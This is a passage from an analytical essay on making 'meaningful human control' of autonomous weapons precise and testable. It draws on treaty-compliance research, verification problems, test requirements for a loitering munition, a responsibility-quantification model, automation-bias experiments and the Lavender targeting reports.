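The threshold needs exceptions for launches it would wrongly forbid, such as the search at sea. States could list them in the treaty, which would keep the power to make exceptions with the states but require them to foresee each case. Schauer describes a looser arrangement, in which people follow a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. A commander could then exceed the limit of five square kilometres over closed sea. Schauer concedes that nobody can know whether such a reason exists without looking at everything the rule was supposed to spare them, but he answers that a quick look is enough. That may be true for a judge, but a commander who wants to launch is likely to find a reason. One remedy, following his point about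 power, is to have a more senior officer decide on exceptions and record the reasons before the launch.

States that cannot agree on numerical limits could agree that each must set its own. The treaty would contain the standard, and each state would have to publish its limits on area, time and targets for every autonomous weapon it fields. The army that fires a munition thousands of times would bear the cost of working out its limit, consistent with Kaplow's analysis, and could change the limit when the sensor changed. Russia and the United States could each still choose their own method, but they would have to make that choice public. A government that set its limit at 300 square kilometres and 24 hours would have to defend those figures to other states.

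## Precision and compliance: what other treaties show

Exact limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search are worth negotiating only if they change what armies do. The critics' argument depends on a stronger assumption, that a requirement nobody can test cannot guide weapons design or law at all. Lawyers and political scientists have long studied the related question of whether states comply better with precisely worded treaties. Their answers are mixed, and very little of their evidence concerns weapons.

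### Precision, obligation and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates international commitments on three scales. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously its rules define the conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is how much authority states have given courts or other third parties to interpret and apply the commitment.

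Commitments vary separately in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give third parties. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to third parties. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. A protocol negotiated in Geneva that required meaningful human control could be fully binding and still very imprecise.

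Abbott and colleagues partly support the critics. They write that many treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance, which casts doubt on the provisions' legal force. One such provision, in a labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, requires the parties to "provide for high labor standards". They also cite a US State Department manual, which treats very general undertakings with no criteria for performance as a frequent sign that states did not mean to bind themselves.

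But they do not regard imprecise wording as a defect in itself. Most of the European Economic Community's original competition rules were imprecise, and the European courts and the Commission developed them into a rich body of law. A treaty on meaningful human control could not be relied on to develop the same way, because attacks in war rarely reach a court.

Abbott and colleagues defined precision separately from compliance so that researchers could ask whether one leads to the other.

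### Why exact wording might help, and why it might not

The international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that states feel a pull to comply with rules they regard as legitimate, and that "determinacy" is one source of legitimacy. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) summarises the idea by explaining that a clearly understood rule makes it easier to judge what states must do and when they have done it.

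Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, give the example of a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical. A state that destroys 500 tons has plainly fallen short. If the duty covers only "substantial quantities", the state can argue that 500 tons is enough, and other states will find it harder to agree on a response.

Exact wording may also change arguments inside a government. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states often breach treaties without deciding to, and that ministries normally follow established rules out of routine. Officials who dislike a treaty tend to argue over the meaning of its words, because it is hard to argue for an outright violation. An officer who wants a munition to search for 70 minutes could argue that people would still have meaningful control over it. Under a 30-minute limit, the same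 officer would have to propose breaking the treaty.

Exact wording can also weaken a rule. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example from Schauer about drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour slower than usual. An instruction to drive slowly brings them down to 40, but a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. Likewise, an army that would normally let a munition search for ten minutes might treat a 30-minute limit as permission to let it search for longer. Drafters also write exact exceptions, which states can exploit as loopholes.

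Full compliance with a treaty's numerical limit achieves little if the limit is wrong. Chayes and Chayes recall that members of the international whaling convention kept entirely within its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Detailed lists also go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, but the lists left out the novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had invented. States had to amend the lists, which required Russia's agreement. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is only about 350 words long and bans the use of poisonous gases and similar substances in war. It covered nerve agents without amendment, although chemists discovered them a decade later. But the Protocol's wording is more general than vague, since nobody doubts that a nerve agent is poisonous, so its survival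 is not a reason to leave the amount of human control undefined.

Strict terms may also keep the most important states out of a treaty. Chayes and Chayes write that these states may refuse stringent rules if they doubt that the parties will comply, and that negotiators may end up with a looser commitment. They think even a looser commitment can be a start toward more serious efforts.

Researchers cannot tell whether precision improves compliance just by checking whether states obey precise treaties more often, because negotiators tend to use precise language for easy tasks and vague language for hard ones. Suppose states agreed to limit searches for targets to 24 hours because none of their munitions could fly for longer. They would all comply, but not because the limit was precise.

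States' reluctance can also cause both weak wording and weak compliance. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional weapons, explains how states that disagree about the merits of an institution, but are under social pressure to create one, settle on a weak version to save face. Rewriting the text of such an agreement would not make those states more willing to comply.

### What armies did

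Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) compares compliance across different parts of the law of war. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of his later book in New Rambler Review, his data cover wars between states from 1899 to 1991 and record how each warring state treated its opponent on nine issues, such as chemical weapons and prisoners of war.

Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to other states' compliance. When both sides had ratified, each was more likely to match the other's conduct. Compliance was lowest where individuals had the most opportunity to commit violations. A single soldier can shoot a prisoner, for example, whereas an army needs special stocks and orders from senior commanders to use gas. Morrow writes that states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons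 and broken the limits on targeting civilians, while the rules on prisoners have worked in some cases and failed in others.

Morrow explains compliance by ratification, reciprocity and the scope for individual violations, not by the precision of the rules. The ban on gas is one of the clearest rules in war, so its clarity may partly explain compliance with it. But the rules on prisoners are among the most detailed, and compliance with them has been mixed. In the Second World War, Germany treated western prisoners much better than Soviet ones. The reviewer attributes this to the Soviet Union's failure to ratify the relevant treaties or show that it would comply with them. The treaties' wording was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Nazi racial policy could explain it at least as well as ratification.

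Morrow argues that a law of war lasts only if all sides share an understanding of how the others will act and each finds it in its own interest to act that way too. In his theory, precise wording still helps with the shared understanding but does little to give each side a reason for restraint.

He opens with a case in which that understanding was missing. In June 1945 American bombers destroyed 22 per cent of the buildings in Fukuoka. On the day Japan announced its surrender, officers there beheaded seventeen captured American airmen under a 1942 Japanese law that classed air raids on Japan as violations of international law, punishable by death. An American commission later convicted the officers of murder. The two sides disagreed about what the law forbade, and no treaty in force dealt specifically with bombing from the air.

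The description of Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* lists "a lack of clarity about what restraint means" among three obstacles to the humane treatment of prisoners in the two world wars. The other two are that some states were less willing than others to limit violence and that restraint is hard to practice on the battlefield.

Wallace (2011), in *Regulating Conflict*, contrasts Morrow's results with a study by Benjamin Valentino and colleagues, who found little restraint from these treaties. But Simmons, reviewing the research on treaty compliance, warns that comparing states that have ratified a treaty with states that have not may underestimate its influence, because the non-ratifiers may have adopted its norms.

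### Clear claims to territory

Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel study the clarity of law more directly, in disputes over land. They propose that clear law can create a "focal point", an outcome both sides expect to converge on. If two states claim the same island and an old treaty plainly gives it to one of them, both leaders know which settlement outsiders will consider reasonable, and the leader who gives way can blame the law.

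Huth, Croco and Appel's *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?* (2011) examined when states in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000 chose negotiation over force, when they reached a final settlement, and when they preferred a court or arbitrator to talks between themselves. It found strong support for the view that law helps when it is unambiguous and clearly favours one side. Their *Bringing Law to the Table* (2013) examined all the negotiated settlements from the same period and found that states with a strong legal advantage were more likely to win favourable terms.

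Clear law does not always calm a dispute. Poliscidata's *When Law Deters and When It Provokes Force in Territorial Disputes*, a short summary of another of their papers, reports that a state with a clear legal advantage is less likely to use force first but more likely to escalate once fighting has begun. In a conference poster on disputes from 1945 to 2012, McDowell (2018) found that clear legal arguments did not by themselves lead states to propose going to court, but did make a proposal more likely once negotiations had repeatedly failed.

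These studies measure how disputes end, not whether states obey a rule. They also combine two conditions, since the law must both be clear and favour one claimant. In the talks on autonomous weapons, no state has a legal claim of that kind. The closest parallel would come later, if a state broke an exact limit and other governments had to decide whether to condemn it. Clear law might help them agree, but only if they knew what the weapon had done.

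### Firm and flexible wording in one agreement

Linos and Pegram avoided the problem that negotiators reserve firm language for easy tasks by studying the Paris Principles, which were adopted without debate. The principles cover national human rights institutions, which are public bodies that investigate abuses and advise governments. In 1991 about fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days to discuss these institutions. Few of them represented governments, and hardly anyone expected a formal text. Four participants drafted one behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993.

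The drafters did not have the time or the information to match firm wording to easy tasks. They worded some safeguards weakly and left out others, largely because they knew little about the Latin American ombudsmen who already had those safeguards.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries gave its institution. The Principles firmly recommend eight, such as establishing the institution by law or in the constitution. They recommend nine more flexibly, such as the power to compel evidence, and omit five, such as protecting officials from dismissal without cause. Institutions founded before the meeting had, on average, 63 per cent of the safeguards that later received firm wording and 64 per cent of those that received flexible wording, so the firmly worded safeguards were not obviously easier to adopt.

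Among institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated probability of including a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they firmly recommended it. Safeguards that the Principles worded flexibly were no more likely to be included than those they omitted. The contrast was greatest in authoritarian states, where the probability rose from 0.42 to 0.81. The table shows how the probabilities changed between institutions founded before and after the meeting.

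| Wording in the Paris Principles | All states | Democracies | Authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Flexible | 0.65 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.44 |

Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted credit for following the Principles but did not want a strong watchdog. These governments could include the safeguards that outsiders would check for and drop the rest. In the case studies, politicians pointed to the flexible wording to justify leaving out safeguards that were common in their region.

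The comparison over time is between different countries, and Linos and Pegram call it tentative. But the firmly worded safeguards became more common, whereas all the safeguards should have become rarer if the countries that founded their institutions later had simply cared less about human rights. The results also concern what governments wrote into their laws, not how the institutions behaved.

The main difficulty in applying Linos and Pegram's study to the debate over "meaningful" is their definition of flexible language. They count a provision as flexible if it is vague, optional or subject to conditions, and in the Paris Principles the usual difference is between "shall" and "may". A treaty under which states "shall ensure meaningful human control" would be vague but not optional. The study is good evidence that wording changes what states do, and it should worry anyone who thinks a soft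 clause is better than none. But it does not show that a vague duty has no more effect than silence.

### Precise but hard to verify

Linos and Pegram expect firm wording to work because outsiders can see when a government ignores it. Anyone can read the law that sets up a human rights institution, but human control over a weapon depends on procedures and software that armies keep secret. An obligation can be precise without being verifiable, and vice versa. It is precise if its text settles what counts as a breach, and verifiable if other states can find out whether a breach has happened.

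Suppose a treaty forbids any munition to search for more than 30 minutes. A state fields one that carries two hours of fuel and sets the limit in software, where an engineer can change it. The state's own reviewers can be certain whether the munition complies by reading the code and timing a search.

An inspector from another country has a much harder job. She can open the casing, but she will find fuel for two hours. She can ask to read the code, but the state will probably refuse, because code that shows how the munition recognises its targets would also help an enemy hide them. If the state demonstrates a munition that stops after 30 minutes, she can't be sure that the thousands in storage would do the same, or that this one would after its next software update.

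Evidence from the battlefield is only a little better. If a munition strikes 70 minutes after launch, the attacker can say that it spent 45 minutes flying to the area before its search began, or that an operator renewed the order along the way. The attacker holds the records that would settle the matter. An enemy who recovered an unexploded munition might read the limit from its memory, unless the designers had encrypted it.

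| Obligation | Does the text settle what is a breach? | Can other states find out the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 1,000 tons of a chemical | Yes | Yes, if inspectors watch |
| Destroy "substantial quantities" of it | Not if the state destroys 500 tons | Yes, if inspectors watch |
| Search for at most 30 minutes, with the limit held in software | Yes, once the text defines "search" | Seldom |
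| Keep meaningful human control | Not in borderline cases | Seldom |

States could make the limit easier to verify by applying it to the hardware. If a munition could carry only enough fuel for 30 minutes, anyone who captured one could measure the tank, and the owner would have to rebuild the weapon to exceed the limit. But endurance is only loosely related to control, so the rule would also forbid a munition that flies for an hour to a distant area and searches it for five minutes, and one that an operator steers throughout a long flight.

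A precise limit that outsiders cannot verify may still restrain a state that wants to comply, because its engineers would know what to build and its lawyers would know when to object. But mutual compliance is harder to sustain. If each side suspects that the other's munitions search for longer than the treaty allows, each has a reason to lengthen its own searches, even if both have complied so far.

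### What carries over to weapons

None of these studies compares exact and inexact wording in rules about weapons. Morrow's data include chemical weapons, but he attributes compliance to other causes. The remaining studies concern borders and human rights institutions, so they apply to autonomous weapons only by analogy.

Morrow's findings suggest that compliance would be better with some parts of a control rule than with others. Senior officials decide on software limits, as they do on the use of gas, so individual soldiers would have few chances to break them. But a breach would be harder to detect than a gas attack, which victims usually recognize, because people attacked by a munition cannot tell how long it was searching. The same findings suggest that compliance would be worst with a duty on operators to examine each target before approving it, because thousands of individuals would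 have to comply and outsiders would seldom see whether they had.

The Paris results are also relevant to a treaty that combines exact limits with a general duty of meaningful human control. Linos and Pegram expect that under an arms control agreement, states with many hostile neighbours would be the most likely to concentrate on the firmly worded provisions and perhaps do less elsewhere, but they did not test this. If they are right, an army under pressure might observe the 30-minute limit, cut operator training and claim to comply with the treaty. Linos and Pegram think drafters could avoid such trade-offs by giving equal emphasis to all the important safeguards. Drafters could do this by wording them all firmly, but also by leaving them all vague.

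This research gives only limited support to the critics' premise that an untestable requirement cannot guide anyone. Flexible wording had no measurable effect on the design of human rights institutions, which is close to what we would expect if the premise were true. But the provisions were mostly optional and belonged to a non-binding agreement.

A vague treaty can also lead to a precise one. In 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was binding but mostly general. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which Abbott and colleagues class as quite precise and elaborate. Rules on human control could develop the same way, but compliance would probably be harder to check. The ozone treaties covered chemicals that factories make and sell by the ton, so governments could use production and trade records. A time limit in a munition's software leaves no comparable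 record outside the army that set it.

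## Turning the phrase into requirements that can be tested

Engineers seldom test a broad aim directly, so the critics' complaint that "meaningful human control" gives them nothing to test applies to other broad aims too. A car's safety, for example, can't be measured directly, but a test driver can measure its stopping distance from 100 kilometres an hour, and a regulator can set a maximum. Somebody first has to decide which properties a safe car has, then write a requirement and devise a test for each one.

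The same steps can apply to the munition that circles over 20 square kilometres of farmland for two hours, looking for missile launchers. Suppose its makers add an operator. The munition sends her a picture of each vehicle it classifies as a launcher and strikes only if she approves.

### From a principle to a test

The principle requires people to keep more than nominal control over each attack. The munition's designers must therefore show that its operator does more than press a button whenever the machine proposes a target.

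The next step is to name the properties of a system that meets the principle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, started from tracking and tracing, the two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had proposed, and looked for properties that designers could work on. They settled on four:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", a stated set of situations in which it may act, and the machine stays within it.
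2. The people and the machine have appropriate and compatible pictures of the system and its surroundings.
3. The responsibility that a person bears matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. The machine's actions are linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

"Operational design domain" comes from self-driving cars, where it means the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for. The moral version also excludes situations the machine could handle but ought not to.

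Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrated the four properties with automated vehicles and hiring software, not weapons. They think a system completely lacking one of the properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four might still fall short. They leave the choice of metrics to whoever designs a particular system. The table lists metrics for the munition, with invented figures.

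| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | It searches only the marked 20 square kilometres, for at most two hours, and proposes nothing within 200 metres of a house | Flights over a range with dummy houses, farm machinery and jamming |
| Compatible pictures | Operators wrongly approve fewer than one false target in ten | Simulated shifts in which testers plant false targets |
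| Ability and authority | An abort takes effect within two seconds, and an operator may reject a target without asking anyone | Timed aborts, and a check of the unit's standing orders |
| Links to responsible people | The system records who approved each target, what was on the screen and for how long | Investigators reconstruct a mock attack from the records |

Testing the limits is ordinary weapons engineering, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires much of it. The operator's authority is easier to overlook. She may have a working "reject" button and still lack authority if her superiors make her justify every rejection but never an approval.

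The hardest requirement to test is the operator's understanding, because testers have to examine a person as well as a machine. They can use much the same statistics as they would to test a fuse. If operators reject all of 29 planted false targets, testers can be 95 per cent confident that operators wrongly approve fewer than one in ten, because at that error rate the chance of 29 rejections in a row would be only about 5 per cent (0.9^29). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred, they would need 299 planted targets, all rejected. They should also spread the targets among many operators, in case one is unusually careful.

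*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a procedure for such trials, drawn from research on partly automated driving. Researchers start from the properties that matter in a given scenario. They then choose questions about participants' experience and measures of behaviour that they expect to match the answers. After running the trial, they revise the questions and measures if participants' comments suggest it. Collecting both kinds of evidence is useful because an operator may feel fully in control while approving everything.

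The procedure includes a warning to choose an automated system that supports human control, because otherwise the trial may only measure how people cope with a bad design. For example, if the munition's camera were too blurry to tell a launcher from a grain lorry, the trial would measure how well operators guess which one they are looking at.

A good result would also hold only for similar conditions. Trained operators who do well over farmland might do badly over a town. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) treats control as varying with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available.

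### What the commander has to know

The operator sees only what the munition sends her. The commander who launched it chose the place, time and weapon, and testing operators won't show whether he chose well.

Jonathan Kwik, then at the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, built his account around that commander, whom he calls the "Deployer". For his article, Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, collected what governments, organisations and scholars had written between 2013 and 2021 about the requirements of human control. He gave every statement equal weight and sorted them into five "facets":

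- Awareness. The commander understands the weapon, the place and how the two will affect each other, including what the enemy might do to interfere.
- Weaponeering. The commander decides whether to use this weapon at all, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control.
- Context control. The commander limits the weapon's targets, area and time, or changes the surroundings, for example by closing a road to civilians.
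- Predictability. The commander can foresee what the weapon is likely to do.
- Accountability. Somebody had the knowledge, and took the decisions, that make it fair to hold them responsible.

Earlier writers had produced similar lists. Kwik added links between the items, which put them in the order a commander meets them. Awareness comes first because the commander needs it to choose a weapon and set its limits. Predictability and accountability result from the other three, so the commander can't secure them directly. The links also allow one item to make up for another. For example, a commander who finds the munition's software hard to understand can send it over two square kilometres instead of twenty.

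To show why awareness matters, Kwik repeats a well-known story about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It seemed very accurate until somebody noticed it was really telling sunny days from cloudy ones. A commander who knew only its accuracy score would have had no reason to avoid using it in the wrong weather.

The links suggest a test that Kwik does not propose. Before each exercise flight in a series, commanders could write down which vehicles they expect the munition to propose, and where. Testers could then compare these forecasts with what it proposed. A commander whose forecasts were no better than those of someone who had never seen the munition would not understand it well enough to launch it.

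Kwik's method works less well where his sources disagree, as they do over what he calls "linked control", a lasting connection through which a person can watch the weapon and intervene. Some consider it essential, and others deny that the law strictly requires it. Kwik included it in his framework with a caveat. For the munition, linked control is the operator's power to approve or reject a target, so we cannot tell from his framework whether the munition needs an operator at all.

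He also leaves open how transparent states must make their systems and how much reconnaissance is legally required before a launch. He expects legal analysis to answer both questions.

### Questions for a weapon review

In its 2017 paper on weapons reviews, the organisation Article 36 turned Moyes's four elements of control into questions for legal reviewers. Applied to the munition, the main ones are roughly these:

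- Which military objects match the target profile, and which other objects or people also match it?
- Can a commander limit the area and time enough to judge the strikes that the munition might make?
- Does anyone understand the warhead's effects well enough, given the uncertainty about where and when it will explode?
- What does the munition report back, and can a commander deactivate it or change its settings after launch?
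- Do the procedures allow for command responsibility, and is someone also accountable for the munition's technical performance?

The first question has a factual answer, which testers can find by showing the munition thousands of pictures of farm machinery and recording which machines it mistakes for a launcher. Most of the others are about whether something is "sufficient" or "enough", and the paper acknowledges that its framework draws no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. But a reviewer with these questions knows what evidence to demand, which she couldn't work out from the word "meaningful" alone.

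The organisation also expected the answers to depend on one another. A system with a broad target profile might need a tighter limit on area and time than one with a narrow profile. A reviewer who checked each item separately could therefore approve a munition whose weaknesses add up, such as a broad target profile, a long search and a poor video link.

Two of its other recommendations would matter a great deal to engineers. A change to a munition's sensors or software should lead to a new review, and if the munition starts taking instructions from a separate computer, reviewers should examine the two as one system. If states ignored the second recommendation, an army could get the munition approved with a human operator and later replace the operator with a program on another computer.

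### How much of the decision is the operator's

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to quantify the human share of a decision made jointly with a machine. In their model, described in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), an operator contributes nothing if knowing the machine's advice is enough to predict her decision, and the decision is entirely hers if the advice doesn't help predict it.

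The measure relies on entropy, a mathematical expression of uncertainty. For an event that happens with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

It is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 if it could equally well go either way. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object, and let X be the operator's decision to strike it or not. Her share of the responsibility is

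Resp = H(X given Y) ÷ H(X)

This is the uncertainty about her decision that remains after we learn the machine's advice, as a fraction of the uncertainty before.

Suppose that over several flights the munition examines 1,000 vehicles, proposes 200 as launchers and dismisses 800. The operator can approve or reject a proposal but can't order a strike on a dismissed vehicle. One operator approves 198 of the 200 proposals, so the munition strikes 19.8 per cent of all the vehicles and H(X) is 0.718. Given the munition's advice, the outcome for the 800 dismissed vehicles is certain. The operator approves 99 per cent of the 200 proposals, so the entropy of each of those decisions is 0.081. The average over all 1,000 vehicles is 0.2 × 0.081 = 0.016. The operator's share is 0.016 ÷ 0.718, or about 2 per cent.

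A second operator approves only 140 of the 200. H(X) is then 0.584, H(X given Y) is 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.176, and her share is about 30 per cent.

The calculation must include the vehicles that the machine dismissed. If an analyst counted only the 200 proposals, the machine's advice would always be "target" and would explain nothing, so the formula would credit both operators with the whole decision.

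Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideal operator, who knows exactly how good the machine is and always makes the best use of its advice. Her share depends mostly on which of the two is better at telling targets from other objects. It falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good by their measure of sensitivity, and is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good. In their model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for her approval or strikes unless she objects, because the model ignores time. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

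Their result is awkward for anyone who wants operators to approve targets, but the measure ignores whether the operator was right. The second operator would score 30 per cent whether she rejected 60 tractors or rejected 60 vehicles at random. A low score can also mean that the machine is excellent and the operator sensibly relies on it. When the two recognise targets equally well, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good at it and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor. A legal minimum score would therefore give designers a reason to build worse machines.

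Douer and Meyer offer the measure as an extra tool for comparing designs. It fits the third of the four properties, that responsibility should match control. An army that held the first operator fully responsible for every strike would blame her for decisions in which her share was 2 per cent. They cite the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who takes the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

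The score also depends on whether the operator and the designers weigh mistakes alike. In one calculation, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. She contributes less than 10 per cent if she and the designers weigh mistakes alike, but her share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if her threshold for calling something a target is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An operator who thinks a mistaken strike is far worse than the designers did will overrule the machine more often.

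### People checking machines

Real operators sometimes accept a system's wrong advice (automation bias) and sometimes reject its correct advice (algorithm aversion). Either error can kill people. In 1988 the Aegis system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) refers to that case and reports one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten pictures, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, the cadet usually received advice from an "AI algorithm"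 or a "human analyst" and could then change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates are 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also took more account of the source, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The description made almost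 no difference to civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training as a possible reason, though they say they can't prove it. Another possible reason is skill. In practice the civilians identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, against 77 per cent for the cadets, so the civilians had good reason to take advice.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates aversion. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, where keeping that answer was not a rejection.

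In the experiment, the cadets had to commit to a judgment before they saw any advice, whereas the munition's operator receives a picture only because the machine has already classified the vehicle as a launcher. Designers could get closer to the experiment by mixing in pictures of vehicles that the machine had rejected and asking her to classify every picture before showing her the machine's answer. This would also provide regular test cases during real operations, but it would give her more to look at.

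Evidence on time pressure comes mostly from other fields. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the consequences worse, because people's answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones. The assistance also seemed to reduce the overall decline in performance caused by time pressure. A trial of the munition should therefore record how bad the mistakes are as well as how many there are, since approving a strike on a full bus is worse than approving one on a parked tractor.

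Many experiments on automation bias may exaggerate it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This suggests that trained operators may be less prone to it, unless their work becomes like a crowd worker's, with a long queue, a reward for speed and little reason to look closely.

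Military AI is meant to shorten such queues with fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as much of it. A twelve-minute survey with ten aircraft can't show how carefully people work under that load for weeks. Accuracy may not help either, since Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

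If operators can't check a machine quickly enough, they could make their decisions earlier. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* borrows the idea from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Commanders would work through slowed-down simulations of a fast system and record in advance what it may do. For the munition, they might replay a hundred earlier proposals without time pressure and then forbid strikes near any building with a vehicle outside. Engineers could test whether the munition obeyed such an instruction much more easily than they could test an operator's concentration. But the instruction covers only what its writers thought of, and a family may shelter somewhere that none of the simulations included.

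### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Israeli officers who approved targets from the Lavender system worked much as the munition's operator would. A machine proposed and a person approved, although Lavender listed people to bomb instead of guiding a weapon. Officers spent twenty seconds on each target, according to Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. One officer, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), described doing dozens a day and having "zero added value as a human". Officers checked that the target was a man, assuming that any woman on the list was a mistake. Early in the war, the army did not require them to look thoroughly into why the system had picked someone or to examine the raw intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that before the war the army had allowed such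 assassinations only after a thorough assessment had shown that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the Israeli military answered that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the relevant definitions under international law. This describes what the rules require, so it does not contradict an officer's account of ignoring them. Kahn and colleagues, however, say in a footnote citing a later *Washington Post* report that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

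The officer may have spent only seconds on each target without being short of time. At twenty seconds each, sixty targets take twenty minutes. If approving targets was the officer's main task, there was enough time to spend several minutes on each. In that case the officer's account and the footnote are both largely right, since officers were neither forced to hurry nor made to look harder. But according to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all", so the load may have been heavier elsewhere. The army's records of when officers opened and approved each file could settle most of this.

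The table takes the twenty-second account as true and asks which of the tests would have exposed the problem.

| Test | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|
| The operator can reject a target | No. The officers could reject targets, and apparently did reject women. |
| The system allows enough time for review | Probably not, if the officers could have taken longer. |
| The machine stays within stated limits | Only partly. The army would have had to state whom it would target and how many errors it would accept, but a system that kept to loose limits would pass. |
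| The commander understands the system | Not by itself. The reports say that the army knew of an error rate of about 10 per cent. |
| A reviewer asks what information the approver will have | Yes, if reviewers treated a targeting program as something to review, and if the procedures did not change afterwards. |
| The operator's share of the decision | Yes. It would have been close to zero, though it would also be close to zero for a careful officer with a nearly perfect machine. |
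| Planted false targets | Yes. A man whom the testers had wrongly put on the list would pass a check of his sex. |
| Records of viewing time and files opened | Yes, if anyone examined them. |

The tests that work mostly examine what officers did, while the ones that don't mostly examine what the system allowed them to do. An engineer therefore can't ensure meaningful control through the munition's design alone. The operator's screen can offer a video, a map and ten minutes to decide, and a unit under pressure can still fall into the habit of approving targets in seconds. Armies would have to repeat the tests during a war and give the results to somebody with the power to act on them. According to Abraham, the people with that power in Gaza had given officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, so they may already have known what a failed test would show.

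### Setting the pass mark

Every test in the munition's table needs a pass mark, which has to be set separately from the trials. Testers can find that operators approve one false target in fifteen, but the requirement that they approve fewer than one in ten did not come from the trials.

One way to get a single answer is to combine several measures into a score. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) does this for cyberattacks by software that acts on its own. The score has five parts, with these weights:

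- how well the state understands the system, 0.25
- how well it can predict the system's actions, 0.25
- whether it can override them, 0.30
- whether it has time to intervene, 0.10
- whether it can audit decisions afterwards, 0.10

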